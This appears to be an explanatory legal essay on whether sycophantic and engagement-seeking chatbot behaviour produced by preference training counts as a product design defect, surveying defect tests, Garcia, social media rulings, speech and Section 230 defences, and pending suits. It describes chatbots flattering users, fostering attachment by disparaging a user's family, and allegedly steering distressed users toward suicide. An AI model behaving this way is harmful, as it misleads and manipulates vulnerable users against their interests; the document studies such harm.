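# When Engagement-Seeking Behaviour in Trained Chatbots Counts as a Design Defect

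## What a design defect is, and how chatbots are trained to please

Product liability is the branch of tort law that lets people injured by a product recover money from the companies that made or sold it. One of its central ideas is the design defect, a flaw in a product's intended plan, shared by every unit, that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. American courts developed the idea in cases about lathes, lawn mowers, loaders and cars. Since 2024, users and their families have been asking courts to apply it to chatbots, programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT that converse in ordinary language.

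The way companies train chatbots makes it hard to decide whether flattery is a design defect. A developer gathers people's ratings of its chatbot's replies and adjusts the chatbot to produce more of the replies that people like. People like agreement and warmth, so the chatbot comes to flatter them, though no engineer told it to. Suppose a user in a bad state of mind talks to it every night for months, reads that his worst ideas are sound, and acts on one of them. The developer will say that nobody designed the flattery, while the user's lawyer will say that the developer designed the process that produced it, could observe the result, and sold the chatbot anyway.

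It is well documented that chatbots can flatter users to a troubling degree. *SycoEval-EM* (2026), a test of chatbots in simulated emergency-care visits, notes that an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o led it to validate users' implausible claims. But plaintiffs' claims about what caused the injuries in chatbot lawsuits are still mostly allegations. Rinkerman (2026), in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, surveys these suits, including *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go forward in 2025. California's courts have since coordinated a group of suits against OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, or JCCP 5431.

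### Three kinds of defect

To hold a manufacturer liable for an injury, a plaintiff has to show that something was wrong with the product. Products that work exactly as they should often hurt people, as Open Casebook's *Products Liability* points out. Lawyers sort defects into three kinds. The usual definitions are in section 2 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998), which CALI's torts casebook *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* reprints.

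A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, even if the maker took every possible care. The standard example is the one soda bottle in ten thousand that explodes. A court can find such a defect by comparing the bad unit with the plans or with other units from the same production line.

That comparison can't reveal a design defect, because every unit follows the same flawed plan. An earth-moving machine designed without rear-view mirrors, for example, is exactly what its maker meant to build. The complaint is that the maker should have designed it differently.

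A product has a warning defect when its maker fails to give the user adequate warnings or instructions. One California plaintiff sued over a telescope that came with inadequate instructions for fitting its sun filter.

The classification matters because each kind of defect requires different proof. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), which CALI includes, a pickup truck's rear axle came apart and a jury awarded the owner $215,380 for a manufacturing defect. The Supreme Court of Texas ordered a new trial because the jury instructions had not required a finding that the truck deviated from Ford's specifications. Without that requirement, the jurors might have been faulting the design, and a design claim in Texas requires proof of a safer alternative.

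Chatbot flattery could arguably be either a design defect or a manufacturing defect. It seems like a design defect because everyone who uses a given version talks to the same trained model. But a developer that had published a policy against flattery could argue that the flattering model departs from its intended design, which is how lawyers describe manufacturing defects. Much of the legal argument about trained behaviour depends on which kind of defect it is.

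### Strict liability and negligence

A plaintiff can usually bring a design claim under two theories: negligence, which concerns the defendant's conduct, and strict liability, which concerns the product. For negligence, the Judicial Council of California's pattern instruction, *CACI No. 1220. Negligence*, requires the plaintiff to prove that the defendant was negligent in designing the product and that this negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The classic statement of strict liability is section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965), under which a seller of a defective product is liable even if it "has exercised all possible care" in preparing and selling the product.

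A developer that conscientiously tested its chatbot for flattery but failed to detect it has a good defence to a negligence claim. That defence may help little under strict liability. The California Supreme Court held in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978) that reasonable precautions do not protect a maker from liability if a jury concludes with hindsight that the design was unsafe.

In practice the gap is narrower for designs than for exploding bottles. Judging a design means asking what else the maker could have done, which is much like asking whether the maker behaved reasonably. A California appeals court wrote in 1998 that the two theories merge in design cases, and the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025) quotes that line among its authorities. The claim seems too strong while *Barker* stands, because the two theories can still differ on who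 has to prove what.

### The two tests for a defective design

Section 402A imposes liability for a product sold "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer." Under its official commentary, a product is unreasonably dangerous if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer, with the knowledge common in the community, would contemplate. Courts derived the consumer-expectation test from this commentary. Under that test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use.

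Under section 2(b) of the Third Restatement, by contrast, a design is defective when a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks, and leaving that alternative out "renders the product not reasonably safe." A reasonable alternative design is a feasible change to the product that would have reduced the harm at acceptable cost. Section 2(b) is the strictest common version of the risk-utility test, under which a product is defective if the design's risks outweigh its benefits, usually judged against a feasible safer design. Consumer expectations are only one factor among several. The commentary makes a narrow exception to the need to prove an alternative, for a design so dangerous and of so little use that no rational person who knew the facts would choose it. A general-purpose chatbot is unlikely to fit that description.

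The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers, states in its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* that the new Restatement supersedes section 402A. A Restatement binds nobody until a court adopts it, and several state supreme courts have refused to do so. They object that section 2(b) reintroduces negligence through the words "foreseeable" and "reasonable", and then requires the plaintiff to prove more than a negligence claim would. They also dispute whether most states require proof of an alternative design. The Third Restatement's reporters regarded this as the majority rule, but the Supreme Court of Kansas found in its own research that most states did not require it.

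California had adopted a third approach twenty years earlier, in a case about an accident in August 1970. Ray Barker, an inexperienced operator filling in for the regular one, was lifting lumber with a high-lift loader on steeply sloping ground. The load seemed to tip, his co-workers shouted to him to jump, and a falling piece of lumber hit him as he scrambled away. His experts blamed the loader's narrow base and lack of outriggers, seat belts and a roll bar, while the defence blamed his inexperience and misuse of the machine. The jury found for the defendants by ten votes to two, after the judge told it that a defective design must be "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use."

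The California Supreme Court reversed, objecting to both parts of that phrase. "Unreasonably dangerous" might lead jurors to excuse a dangerous product merely because consumers already expected it to be unsafe. "Intended use" was too narrow, because a manufacturer is also responsible for uses it could reasonably foresee. A company that built a general chatbot for writing and coding therefore cannot settle the question by saying it never meant people to confide in the chatbot, if it could have foreseen that they would.

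In place of the old instruction the court set out two alternative routes. A plaintiff wins by proving that the product failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Or the plaintiff proves that the design proximately caused the injury, and the defendant then fails to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its inherent risks. (California lawyers call this second route the risk-benefit test. It is a version of the risk-utility test.) Jurors may consider, among other things:

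- how grave the danger is, and how likely
- whether a safer alternative was feasible, and what it would have cost
- what the alternative would have made worse, for the product and for the consumer

*Barker* is best known for shifting the burden of proof on that second route. Elsewhere, the plaintiff must persuade the jury that the risks were too great. In California, once the plaintiff makes an initial showing that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must persuade the jury that the risks were not too great, and merely producing some evidence is not enough. The California Supreme Court reasoned that facts such as the cost and feasibility of other designs are technical matters "peculiarly within the knowledge of the manufacturer." That reasoning applies with more force to a chatbot than to a loader, because an outside engineer can measure a loader's wheelbase, but a chatbot's ratings,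 training runs and internal test results are on the developer's servers.

The rule is still in place. California's current risk-benefit instruction, in the Judicial Council of California's *Series 1200*, has "Shifting Burden of Proof" in its title, and the council's July 2026 supplement, *Civil Jury Instructions* (2026), did not revise any of the product liability instructions.

### Which test governs where

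Florida kept the consumer-expectation test. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide Corporation* (2015), a man with mesothelioma had won a verdict of about $14 million over an asbestos product, but an appeals court faulted him for not offering an alternative design. The Florida Supreme Court ruled that he didn't have to offer one. It reasoned that manufacturers create consumers' expectations through the image they give a product, and should answer for them. Either side may still present evidence about alternative designs, and a defendant may argue that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

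Florida's pattern jury instructions changed in February 2020 to make clear that a plaintiff may use the risk-utility test but does not have to. The Florida Supreme Court authorised the wording in *In re Standard Jury Instructions* (2020) without vouching for its correctness. Later that year, an appeals court approved giving a risk-utility instruction alone in a case about a surgical device that patients encounter only through their doctors. Rumberger's *Fourth DCA Adopts Risk-Utility Test as the Standard* describes the ruling as significant but limited.

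In Texas, by contrast, section 82.005 of the Texas Legislature's *Civil Practice and Remedies Code* requires the claimant to prove that there was a "safer alternative design". This is a design that would probably have prevented the injury or significantly reduced its risk, without substantially impairing the product's utility, and that was economically and technologically feasible when the product left the maker's control. Texas courts also weigh the product's risks against its utility, so a claimant who proves a safer alternative can still lose.

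New York's highest court adopted the risk-utility test in *Voss v. Black & Decker* (1983), and there too the plaintiff must show that a safer design was feasible. New York still uses consumer expectations in a separate claim for breach of implied warranty. The two claims can have different outcomes. In *Denny v. Ford Motor Co.* (1995), the same court let stand a jury's finding that an off-road vehicle had no design defect under strict liability but that Ford had breached the implied warranty.

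| State | Test in a strict liability design claim | Must the plaintiff prove a safer alternative? | Main authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Either test. On risk-utility, the burden shifts to the defendant once the plaintiff shows causation | No | *Barker* (1978) |
| Florida | Consumer-expectation. The plaintiff may use risk-utility, and one appeals court allowed it alone for a complex medical device | No, but both sides may offer evidence on it | *Aubin* (2015) |
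| Texas | Risk-utility | Yes, by statute | Section 82.005 |
| New York | Risk-utility. Consumer expectations govern the separate warranty claim | Yes | *Voss* (1983) |

A lawsuit over the same chatbot conversation could therefore end differently in San Francisco and in Houston. A Texas plaintiff has no design claim without an expert who can describe a less flattering and equally useful chatbot. In California, the developer would have to explain why its design was worth the risk.

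### How a chatbot is made

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a network of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025), a paper by psychiatrists and AI researchers on chatbots and mental illness, briefly explains how developers build one, and most accounts describe the same stages.

In pretraining, the developer has the model predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) throughout an enormous body of text. After each batch of text, an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its prediction error. The resulting model can plausibly continue almost any text, such as a quarrel or a recipe, but it is not yet a good assistant.

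**Supervised fine-tuning.** Next, the developer trains the model on examples of good conversations, and the model's replies start to resemble them. People choose or write these examples, so they are a fairly direct record of what the developer was aiming for.

The next stage, **preference optimization**, matters most for flattery. It trains the model to produce replies that people, or a model of their judgments, rate higher. In the standard version, the model writes two or more replies to the same message and a person marks the best one. From many thousands of these comparisons, the developer trains a reward model, a second model that scores replies as the human raters probably would. The chatbot then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the chatbot's parameters to raise the scores while limiting how far it drifts from where it started. Engineers call this reinforcement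 learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes it as the dominant method for models in commercial use. Some developers replace part of the human judging with an AI that applies written principles.

The finished model receives text and continues it. Before the user's first message, the developer inserts a **system prompt**, a set of instructions on things like tone, persona and forbidden subjects that the user normally never sees. It is written in ordinary sentences, so an employee can rewrite it in an afternoon.

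**Product features.** The company builds an application around the model, with memory that carries facts about the user between conversations, filters that block some outputs, and perhaps a choice of characters, a voice or reminders to come back. Plaintiffs suing social media companies have already targeted similar features, such as endless scrolling and push notifications (Ulmer, Phillips and Walton, *USA Trends and Developments*, 2026).

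A lawyer can trace some stages to a human decision more easily than others. Somebody wrote the system prompt and approved the memory feature, but the outcome of preference optimization is spread over billions of parameters, and no document lists what the model learned. Dohnány and colleagues argue that a rater's approval is only a stand-in for what the developer wants, which includes accuracy, fairness and the user's long-term good. Raters favour answers that confirm their beliefs or make them feel better, so a model trained to win their approval may validate people simply because validation feels good. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out conditions under which a slant in the preference data carries over into the reward and then into the model's behaviour.

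### Four terms for the behaviour

*Sycophancy* is agreeing with, flattering or validating a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Suppose a man tells a chatbot he has stopped taking his blood-pressure tablets because he feels fine, and asks whether that was sensible. A sycophantic reply congratulates him on listening to his body. A better one explains that high blood pressure usually causes no symptoms and that he should ring his doctor before changing anything. The better reply can be just as kind, since warmth alone is not sycophancy. In *SycoEval-EM*'s simulated consultations, two of the models never gave in to a patient's request for care that guidelines advise against, even though they were instructed to communicate with empathy.

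*Attachment-fostering behaviour* means replies that encourage a user to form an emotional bond with the chatbot or depend on it. For example, a woman writes that her sister is visiting and she may not log on tomorrow. The chatbot answers that it will be counting the hours, and that it doubts her sister understands her the way it does. An accuracy test would detect no factual error in that answer. Any harm would come from making her sister seem like worse company than the chatbot.

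*Engagement-seeking behaviour* is the wider term for replies that tend to prolong or increase use. It includes sycophancy, attachment-fostering and simpler habits, like ending every answer with a new question. The term describes an effect and doesn't imply that the model intends it. A plaintiff would have to prove that the developer wanted the effect. Dohnány and colleagues use "companionship-reinforcing behaviours" for a similar group, which also includes human-like features and replies that deepen a user's isolation.

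*Emergent behaviour* is behaviour that results from training without the developer having specified it. The term describes a behaviour's origin, so behaviour covered by any of the other three terms may or may not be emergent. A general assistant's declarations of affection may be emergent, while a companion app may produce the same sentences because its system prompt describes a devoted girlfriend. Identical replies can therefore raise different legal questions depending on their origin.

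How common these behaviours are remains unclear. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) cites an analysis by Moore and colleagues of more than 391,000 messages, which found sycophancy in over 70% of the chatbots' messages. It also found that the chatbots were 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest after the user had done so. But the messages came from users who had suffered bad outcomes, so these figures can't be taken as rates for ordinary use.

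### The order of the decisions

A court or lawyer handling such a case has to answer several questions, and a "no" to some of them ends the design claim.

1. Does product liability law apply to a chatbot at all, or is the chatbot a service, or protected speech?
2. Did training produce the behaviour, and what evidence ties the developer's rewards to the replies that this user received?
3. If the behaviour was emergent, does it still belong to the developer's design?
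4. Would an ordinary consumer have expected the chatbot to be safer than it was?
5. What should the developer have foreseen when it released the model?
6. Was there a reasonable alternative design, meaning a chatbot that flatters less and remains useful at acceptable cost?
7. Do the design's risks outweigh its benefits, including the benefits to the many users who came to no harm?
8. Did the behaviour cause this injury? A California plaintiff has to make an initial showing on this point before the burden of proof on question 7 moves to the developer.

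## Deciding whether product liability law applies

A court needs to decide whether a chatbot's design was defective only if the chatbot is a product. Developers therefore raise this issue at the start of a case, in a motion to dismiss. At that stage the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. Developers usually argue that a chatbot is a service, that the First Amendment protects its output as speech, or that a federal statute known as Section 230 shields the company.

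If a court decides that a chatbot is a service rather than a product, the plaintiff can often still sue for ordinary negligence. But the plaintiff must then prove that the company behaved unreasonably. In California, the plaintiff also loses the benefit of the *Barker* rule, which requires a manufacturer to justify its design.

### App and expression in *Garcia*

The best-known ruling on a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had spent months on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to simulated fictional characters, celebrities and professionals. According to the complaint, he fell in love with a character modelled on a *Game of Thrones* heroine, became withdrawn, and died by suicide in February 2024, moments after his last exchange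 with it. The defendants were Character Technologies, which makes the app, its two founders, and Google, where the founders had earlier built similar technology.

On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let the other claims against these defendants proceed, including strict product liability and negligence.

The defendants had argued that Character.AI was a service. Florida law gave Conway little guidance on what counts as a product. Section 402A lists examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair, but doesn't define the word. The Third Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property, and includes other things, such as electricity, when their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. Florida's Supreme Court decides whether to extend strict liability by looking at the doctrine's purpose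 and at what other states have done. The court had already extended it to protect injured bystanders and to cover companies that lease out goods.

Courts have long refused to treat ideas as products. They rejected product claims by families who blamed violence on video games and films, and a similar claim about *Dungeons & Dragons*. But there is some authority, though fairly thin, for treating an app as a product. A Florida trial court found that Lyft's app was a product in a suit by a plaintiff who said the app had distracted the driver who hit him. That claim concerned how the app worked, not any idea in it. Conway also quoted a similar recommendation in a case about the dating app Grindr, though the parties ended that case before the presiding judge adopted it.

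Garcia's complaint made allegations about both content, such as sexual conversations and characters' remarks about suicide, and design. It alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, lacked a way to report problems, and did not let users exclude indecent material, and that the company had programmed its characters with human mannerisms. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects." She held that Character.AI was a product as far as the claims concerned flaws in the app itself, but not as far as they concerned "ideas or expressions within the app."

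One item on Conway's list, the chatbot's mannerisms, matters a great deal for engagement-seeking behaviour. The mannerisms in the complaint included a simulated stutter and sounds like "Uhm", and she counted them as design even though they are made of text. Similarly, when she allowed a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component, she identified the defect as the human-like nature of the language model itself. On her approach, then, a chatbot's design includes at least some of the ways it talks.

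### Static products and interactive ones

The closest California ruling is the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (October 2023), in which young people alleged that Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube had addicted them. Judge Carolyn Kuhl dismissed their strict liability claims and the negligence claims they had pleaded under product liability law, but she let a claim for ordinary negligence continue.

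Kuhl started from the history of the doctrine. Judges created strict product liability for a mass-production economy, in which buyers had no dealings with the manufacturer and could not inspect what they bought. A social media company, by contrast, deals directly with its users and adjusts what each of them sees, so she considered the platforms more like services.

She also thought that neither test for a defective design would work, because both depend on the product being static and having a known function. People expect a lawn mower to cut grass without cutting their feet. But a grandmother may use a social network only to see pictures of her grandchildren, while a business uses it to find customers. A jury would therefore have no single expectation to apply and no agreed benefit to weigh against the risks.

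Finally, Kuhl thought that strict liability did not suit the complaint, because the plaintiffs were accusing the companies of deliberately maximising children's use. The alleged defects were, in her words, "features" rather than "bugs". She thought negligence law could deal with that conduct directly, and compared using product liability to fitting "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole."

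The argument about static products is stronger for chatbots, since the same person may use one chatbot to fix code, plan a holiday and talk about a divorce. The argument about deliberate conduct applies less well, because the developer may not have planned the flattery. Kuhl herself noted that strict liability was meant to reach design dangers that the manufacturer had not analysed, and emergent behaviour can fit that description.

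A plaintiff can also argue that a chatbot's defect is uniform across users. In 1985 a California appeals court applied strict liability to an aviation chart that left out the highest ground near an airport. Kuhl distinguished the chart because every pilot who used it would face the same defect. Chatbot users receive different words, but from one shared model, and its tendency to agree could be as uniform as an error on a chart.

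A month after Kuhl's ruling, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers took a different approach in the parallel federal cases in Northern California. She considered each feature that the plaintiffs attacked, rather than the whole platform, and asked whether it was more like tangible property or more like ideas and expression. She treated missing parental controls and weak age checks as product defects. Physical goods have comparable safeguards, such as child-resistant caps on medicine bottles. She dismissed the claims about some other features because of Section 230.

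A judge who follows Kuhl would reject strict liability for the entire chatbot application, while one who follows Gonzalez Rogers could allow it for the memory feature and the missing age check but not for the model's replies. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a legal guide, cites *Garcia* as confirmation that courts are extending the feature-based method to standalone AI systems. That seems premature, because *Garcia* is one trial judge's order at the pleading stage. None of these three rulings binds other trial judges, including the one handling the JCCP 5431 cases in San Francisco.

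### Is the output speech?

The defendants in *Garcia* also argued that the First Amendment barred every claim, because Character.AI's users have a right to receive its output. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, as a beer seller had once done for its customers in challenging a law against selling beer to young men. But the company still had to show that the output was speech. It compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but didn't explain how the two were alike.

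Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about how social media companies select posts. Barrett accepted that an algorithm can carry out a human decision to exclude a message. She was less sure about an algorithm that shows people "whatever the algorithm thinks the user will like", or about a company that leaves the judgment to a language model. Conway thought Character.AI's output had more in common with these doubtful cases. She was "not prepared" to call it speech "at this stage", which left the defendants free to raise the question again with evidence.

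Character Technologies asked her to certify the question for an immediate appeal, and several civil liberties groups filed briefs in support. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, 2025) argued that arranging words into intelligible messages is the plainest example of speech. It said that developers shape the output through training and users shape it through their prompts, and that courts protect the process of creating speech as well as the result. FIRE also warned that if chatbot output isn't speech, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise its officials, and a chatbot couldn't defame anyone, since defamation requires a false statement.

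People have sued over defamation by chatbots, and one such suit survived Google's attempt to end it in July 2026 (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). These suits support FIRE's view that chatbot output is speech, but they also show that calling it speech doesn't settle whether the chatbot's maker is liable for it.

The Center for Democracy & Technology and Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) is especially relevant to sycophancy because it discusses how developers train chatbots. The two groups took no side on who should win. They argued that a company makes editorial choices when it tells its human raters what to reward, such as plain language for the general public, formal language for lawyers, or even one side of the abortion debate. They compared these choices to a cable company choosing its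 channels, and said that the right to make them doesn't depend on perfect control over the final message.

This argument works better for traits that the developer wanted. A company that tells its raters to prefer formal prose is plausibly expressing something through the result, but a company that has published a policy against flattery can hardly claim that its chatbot's flattery is its message. If it says it chose the flattery, it comes close to admitting that the flattery is part of its design. Relying on users' right to receive the output avoids this problem, which may be one reason the defendants did so.

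The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, attacked the order more broadly. He thought it obvious that strings of words are speech, and said the real question was who is speaking. He called Conway's line between the app and its expression "illusory", because nobody can describe a defect in the app without describing what the app does. He also considered a developer's design choices expressive, and said the First Amendment may prevent courts from requiring some of the fixes. For example, he said the government categorically could not require age checks online. A month later, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornographic websites. This weakens his example, although the case was about sexual material and not conversation in general.

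Goldman also argues that the law should never treat intangible things as products. But California's courts have applied strict liability to electricity, and the Florida court in the Lyft case applied it to an app.

Kuhl, who had sided with the companies on strict liability, gave some of the best replies to the speech objection. She refused to dismiss the negligence claim on First Amendment grounds because the plaintiffs were complaining about how the platforms functioned. She compared the platforms' design features to the paper and binding of a volume of Shakespeare's sonnets, and the posts to the sonnets themselves. She also relied on a 1975 California Supreme Court decision about a radio station whose prize contest had sent listeners racing through city streets. The court held the station liable for a resulting death, even though the station's words had caused the danger.

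Some cases weigh against liability. In 1988 a California appeals court rejected a suit by parents who blamed their son's suicide on a song, because the musicians had released it to the general public and had not aimed it at causing a suicide. A chatbot, by contrast, composes its reply for one person, sometimes just after that person has described being in distress. It is unclear how much weight a court would give that difference.

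*Garcia* will not resolve whether product liability law applies to chatbots. Conway refused to certify the appeal, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any ruling on the merits or any review of her reasoning by an appeals court. She had decided only that Garcia could try to prove there was a defect. Meetali Jain, one of Garcia's lawyers, went further in a statement published by the Center for Humane Technology, welcoming the order as recognising a mother's right to hold companies accountable for "a defective product". The article *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* concludes more cautiously that existing liability law seems flexible enough to deal with harm from AI without new doctrines.

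### Is a sycophantic reply design or content?

In the earlier example, a man stops taking his blood-pressure tablets and his chatbot congratulates him on listening to his body. On Conway's reasoning, this reply might be a matter of design, because it was possible only given how the company trained the model. But the same is true of every sentence a chatbot produces. If that were enough to make a reply a matter of design, her exception for ideas and expressions would cover nothing, which is roughly Goldman's complaint.

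Another approach is to ask whether the company could have fixed the problem without changing the content. The federal appeals court for the western states reasoned this way in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a case about a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. Parents alleged that the filter had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously fast before a fatal crash. Snap could have removed the filter without altering anything its users posted. A chatbot company can likewise add an age check without changing the chatbot's replies, but it would have to change those replies to stop the chatbot from flattering users.

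By that measure, the reply about the tablets looks like content. But *Lemmon* was about Section 230, and the court was trying to avoid holding Snap liable for other people's posts. The chatbot's reply isn't anyone else's post, so it matters less that the fix would change the words.

It may help to ask what the plaintiff's claim depends on. If he says the chatbot told him it was safe to stop taking his tablets, he is complaining about bad information, and courts have been reluctant to accept such complaints under product liability law. In 1991 a US appeals court refused to treat the contents of a mushroom guide as a product, although readers had relied on it and become ill.

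Suppose he says instead that the chatbot endorses whatever its user has already decided. His claim then no longer depends on the idea about tablets. The same model would have praised him just as warmly for continuing to take them, so its praise doesn't convey any view about blood pressure. He is attacking a general tendency to match replies to the user's opinion, which is much easier to describe as a design and resembles Barrett's example of an algorithm that gives people whatever it predicts they will like.

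This doesn't fully remove the difficulty. Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy, so a jury would still have to decide that the agreement was unwarranted. A doctor's evidence could help it decide that about a claim on blood pressure. The decision would be harder if the user wanted to leave his wife or change his religion, and in such cases the First Amendment objection regains much of its force.

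In *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard* (2025), a federal judge in Illinois rejected claims that games had addicted their players. The plaintiffs said that the companies could fix the features without changing the content. As FIRE noted in its brief, the judge compared this to forbidding authors to end chapters on cliffhangers and reasoning that the book's content is unchanged because only a chapter heading has moved. The same comparison could be made with a rule against flattery.

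A plaintiff probably does best by treating sycophancy as a measurable tendency across many conversations and using his own transcript to show that he was exposed to it. A claim based on a single sentence, however shocking, is the most vulnerable to dismissal. Some attachment-fostering behaviour is a stronger basis for a claim, since Conway had already treated simulated human mannerisms as a matter of design.

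### Section 230

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 to protect websites from liability for what their users post. Its main provision bars treating the provider of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". Companies can still be liable for their own speech. Section 230 played no part in Conway's order.

A chatbot developer may struggle to claim Section 230's protection for third-party content because its own model wrote the reply. Developers can respond that the model learned from text other people wrote and that it answers users' prompts. That argument is reasonable when a chatbot reproduces a paragraph from somebody's website, but much weaker when the chatbot tells a user that his plan is brilliant, since no third party said so. During a Supreme Court argument in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated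 text goes beyond selecting or digesting other people's content and would not be protected. His remark was tentative, and the court decided that case on other grounds.

The defence is also hard to reconcile with the First Amendment argument. FIRE and its allies describe chatbot output as partly the developer's own expression. If that is right, the output isn't purely information from "another" provider. Goldman noticed that the *Garcia* defendants had avoided this problem by relying on listeners' rights, which let them claim protection for the output without saying who had published it. They may not be able to avoid the question of who published it indefinitely.

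Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* suggests that OpenAI would find it hard to present itself as a neutral channel for other people's words, because the company publishes system cards that explain how it shapes and filters its models' output.

### The Meta verdicts

Two juries reached verdicts against social media companies in March 2026. On 24 March, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act by misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangering children. Meta was ordered to pay $375 million in civil penalties. The next day, in *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms*, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing and operating their platforms. It concluded that design features had caused addiction and harmed mental health, and it awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages.

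Stanford Law School's essay describes the attack on features such as infinite scrolling as a move into "product liability territory", which is true only in a loose sense. The New Mexico claim arose under a consumer protection statute. The California case, part of the proceeding that Kuhl oversees, reached a jury on a negligence claim that she had allowed. So neither verdict shows that a platform is a product under strict liability, and a jury's verdict doesn't bind other courts anyway.

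The verdicts show how much a plaintiff gains by surviving a motion to dismiss. According to the essay, the plaintiffs won these cases in discovery, when each side has to hand over documents. The New Mexico jury saw internal Meta documents and employee warnings that the company had disregarded. A chatbot plaintiff would hope for similar records about user ratings and tests for flattery. But engineers decided to build infinite scrolling, and a jury may find it harder to see a chatbot's learned habit of agreement as a design decision.

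The essay focuses mainly on *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, an Illinois suit in which an insurer accuses ChatGPT of practising law without a licence. ChatGPT had told a user that her lawyer's advice was wrong. The essay proposes that the defect is the lack of a safeguard that would have made the system decline to give legal advice. This is another attempt to turn a complaint about one reply into one about how the company built the system.

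### The pending motions by Google and OpenAI

In *Gavalas v. Google*, a federal court in California has to consider whether Google's chatbot, Gemini, is a product. According to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*, Joel Gavalas sued in March 2026 over the suicide of his 36-year-old son Jonathan, alleging that Gemini had manipulated Jonathan into delusions. Mekelburg, Metz and Arroyo (2026), in *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*, report that the suit also alleges Jonathan voiced doubts several times and Gemini's replies steered him back towards the plan. Allegations like these concern particular messages, which are the hardest to classify as design under Conway's distinction.

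Google moved to dismiss on 15 May 2026. It argues that the dynamic outputs of AI chatbots are not suitable targets for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). Google also says that the father has no basis for his claims under California's unfair competition law.

The argument about dynamic outputs is close to Kuhl's reasoning about static products. Its weakness is that many ordinary products respond to their surroundings. A car's anti-lock brakes behave differently on different roads, and a court can still ask whether the maker designed them badly. A chatbot differs from these products in the enormous range of things it can say. That range may make a defect hard to prove, but it isn't clear why it should stop the chatbot from being a product.

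OpenAI faces this question in suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Cross (2026) reported in August, in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*, that a survivor, Reese Gourley, had sued the company. In September, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss another suit, in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

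Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI went further in October, arguing in three of the suits that ChatGPT can't be considered a product at all and that chatbots aren't liable when a criminal uses factual information. One victim's widow has told the court that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

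No court appears to have ruled on Google's motion or OpenAI's by early December 2026. A decision in the Florida suits would be an imperfect guide to sycophancy cases, because OpenAI argues there partly that it supplied facts to someone who then harmed other people. A judge could accept that argument without addressing a chatbot that harms its own user by agreeing with him.

*Gavalas* is the closer match, and plaintiffs are filing similar cases. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* describes a product liability suit that reached a California federal court in November 2026. A North Carolina couple allege that Gemini, which their 13-year-old daughter used on a school-issued laptop, led her into a "life-threatening obsession".

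### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle part of this question by statute. In September 2025 Megan Garcia testified before the Senate about her son's death and objected, in her written testimony, to design choices such as a memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids" (Garcia, 2025). Later that month Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for harm from defective ones.

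The act would defeat the argument that a chatbot is a service, but not the First Amendment argument, because Congress cannot override the Constitution with an ordinary statute. Congress has not yet passed the bill. If it does not do so before the current Congress ends in January 2027, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

State legislation has not settled whether an AI system is a product. California's AB 316 stops developers from arguing in their defence that their AI acted autonomously, but it does not address that question. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, by contrast, expressly counts software as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

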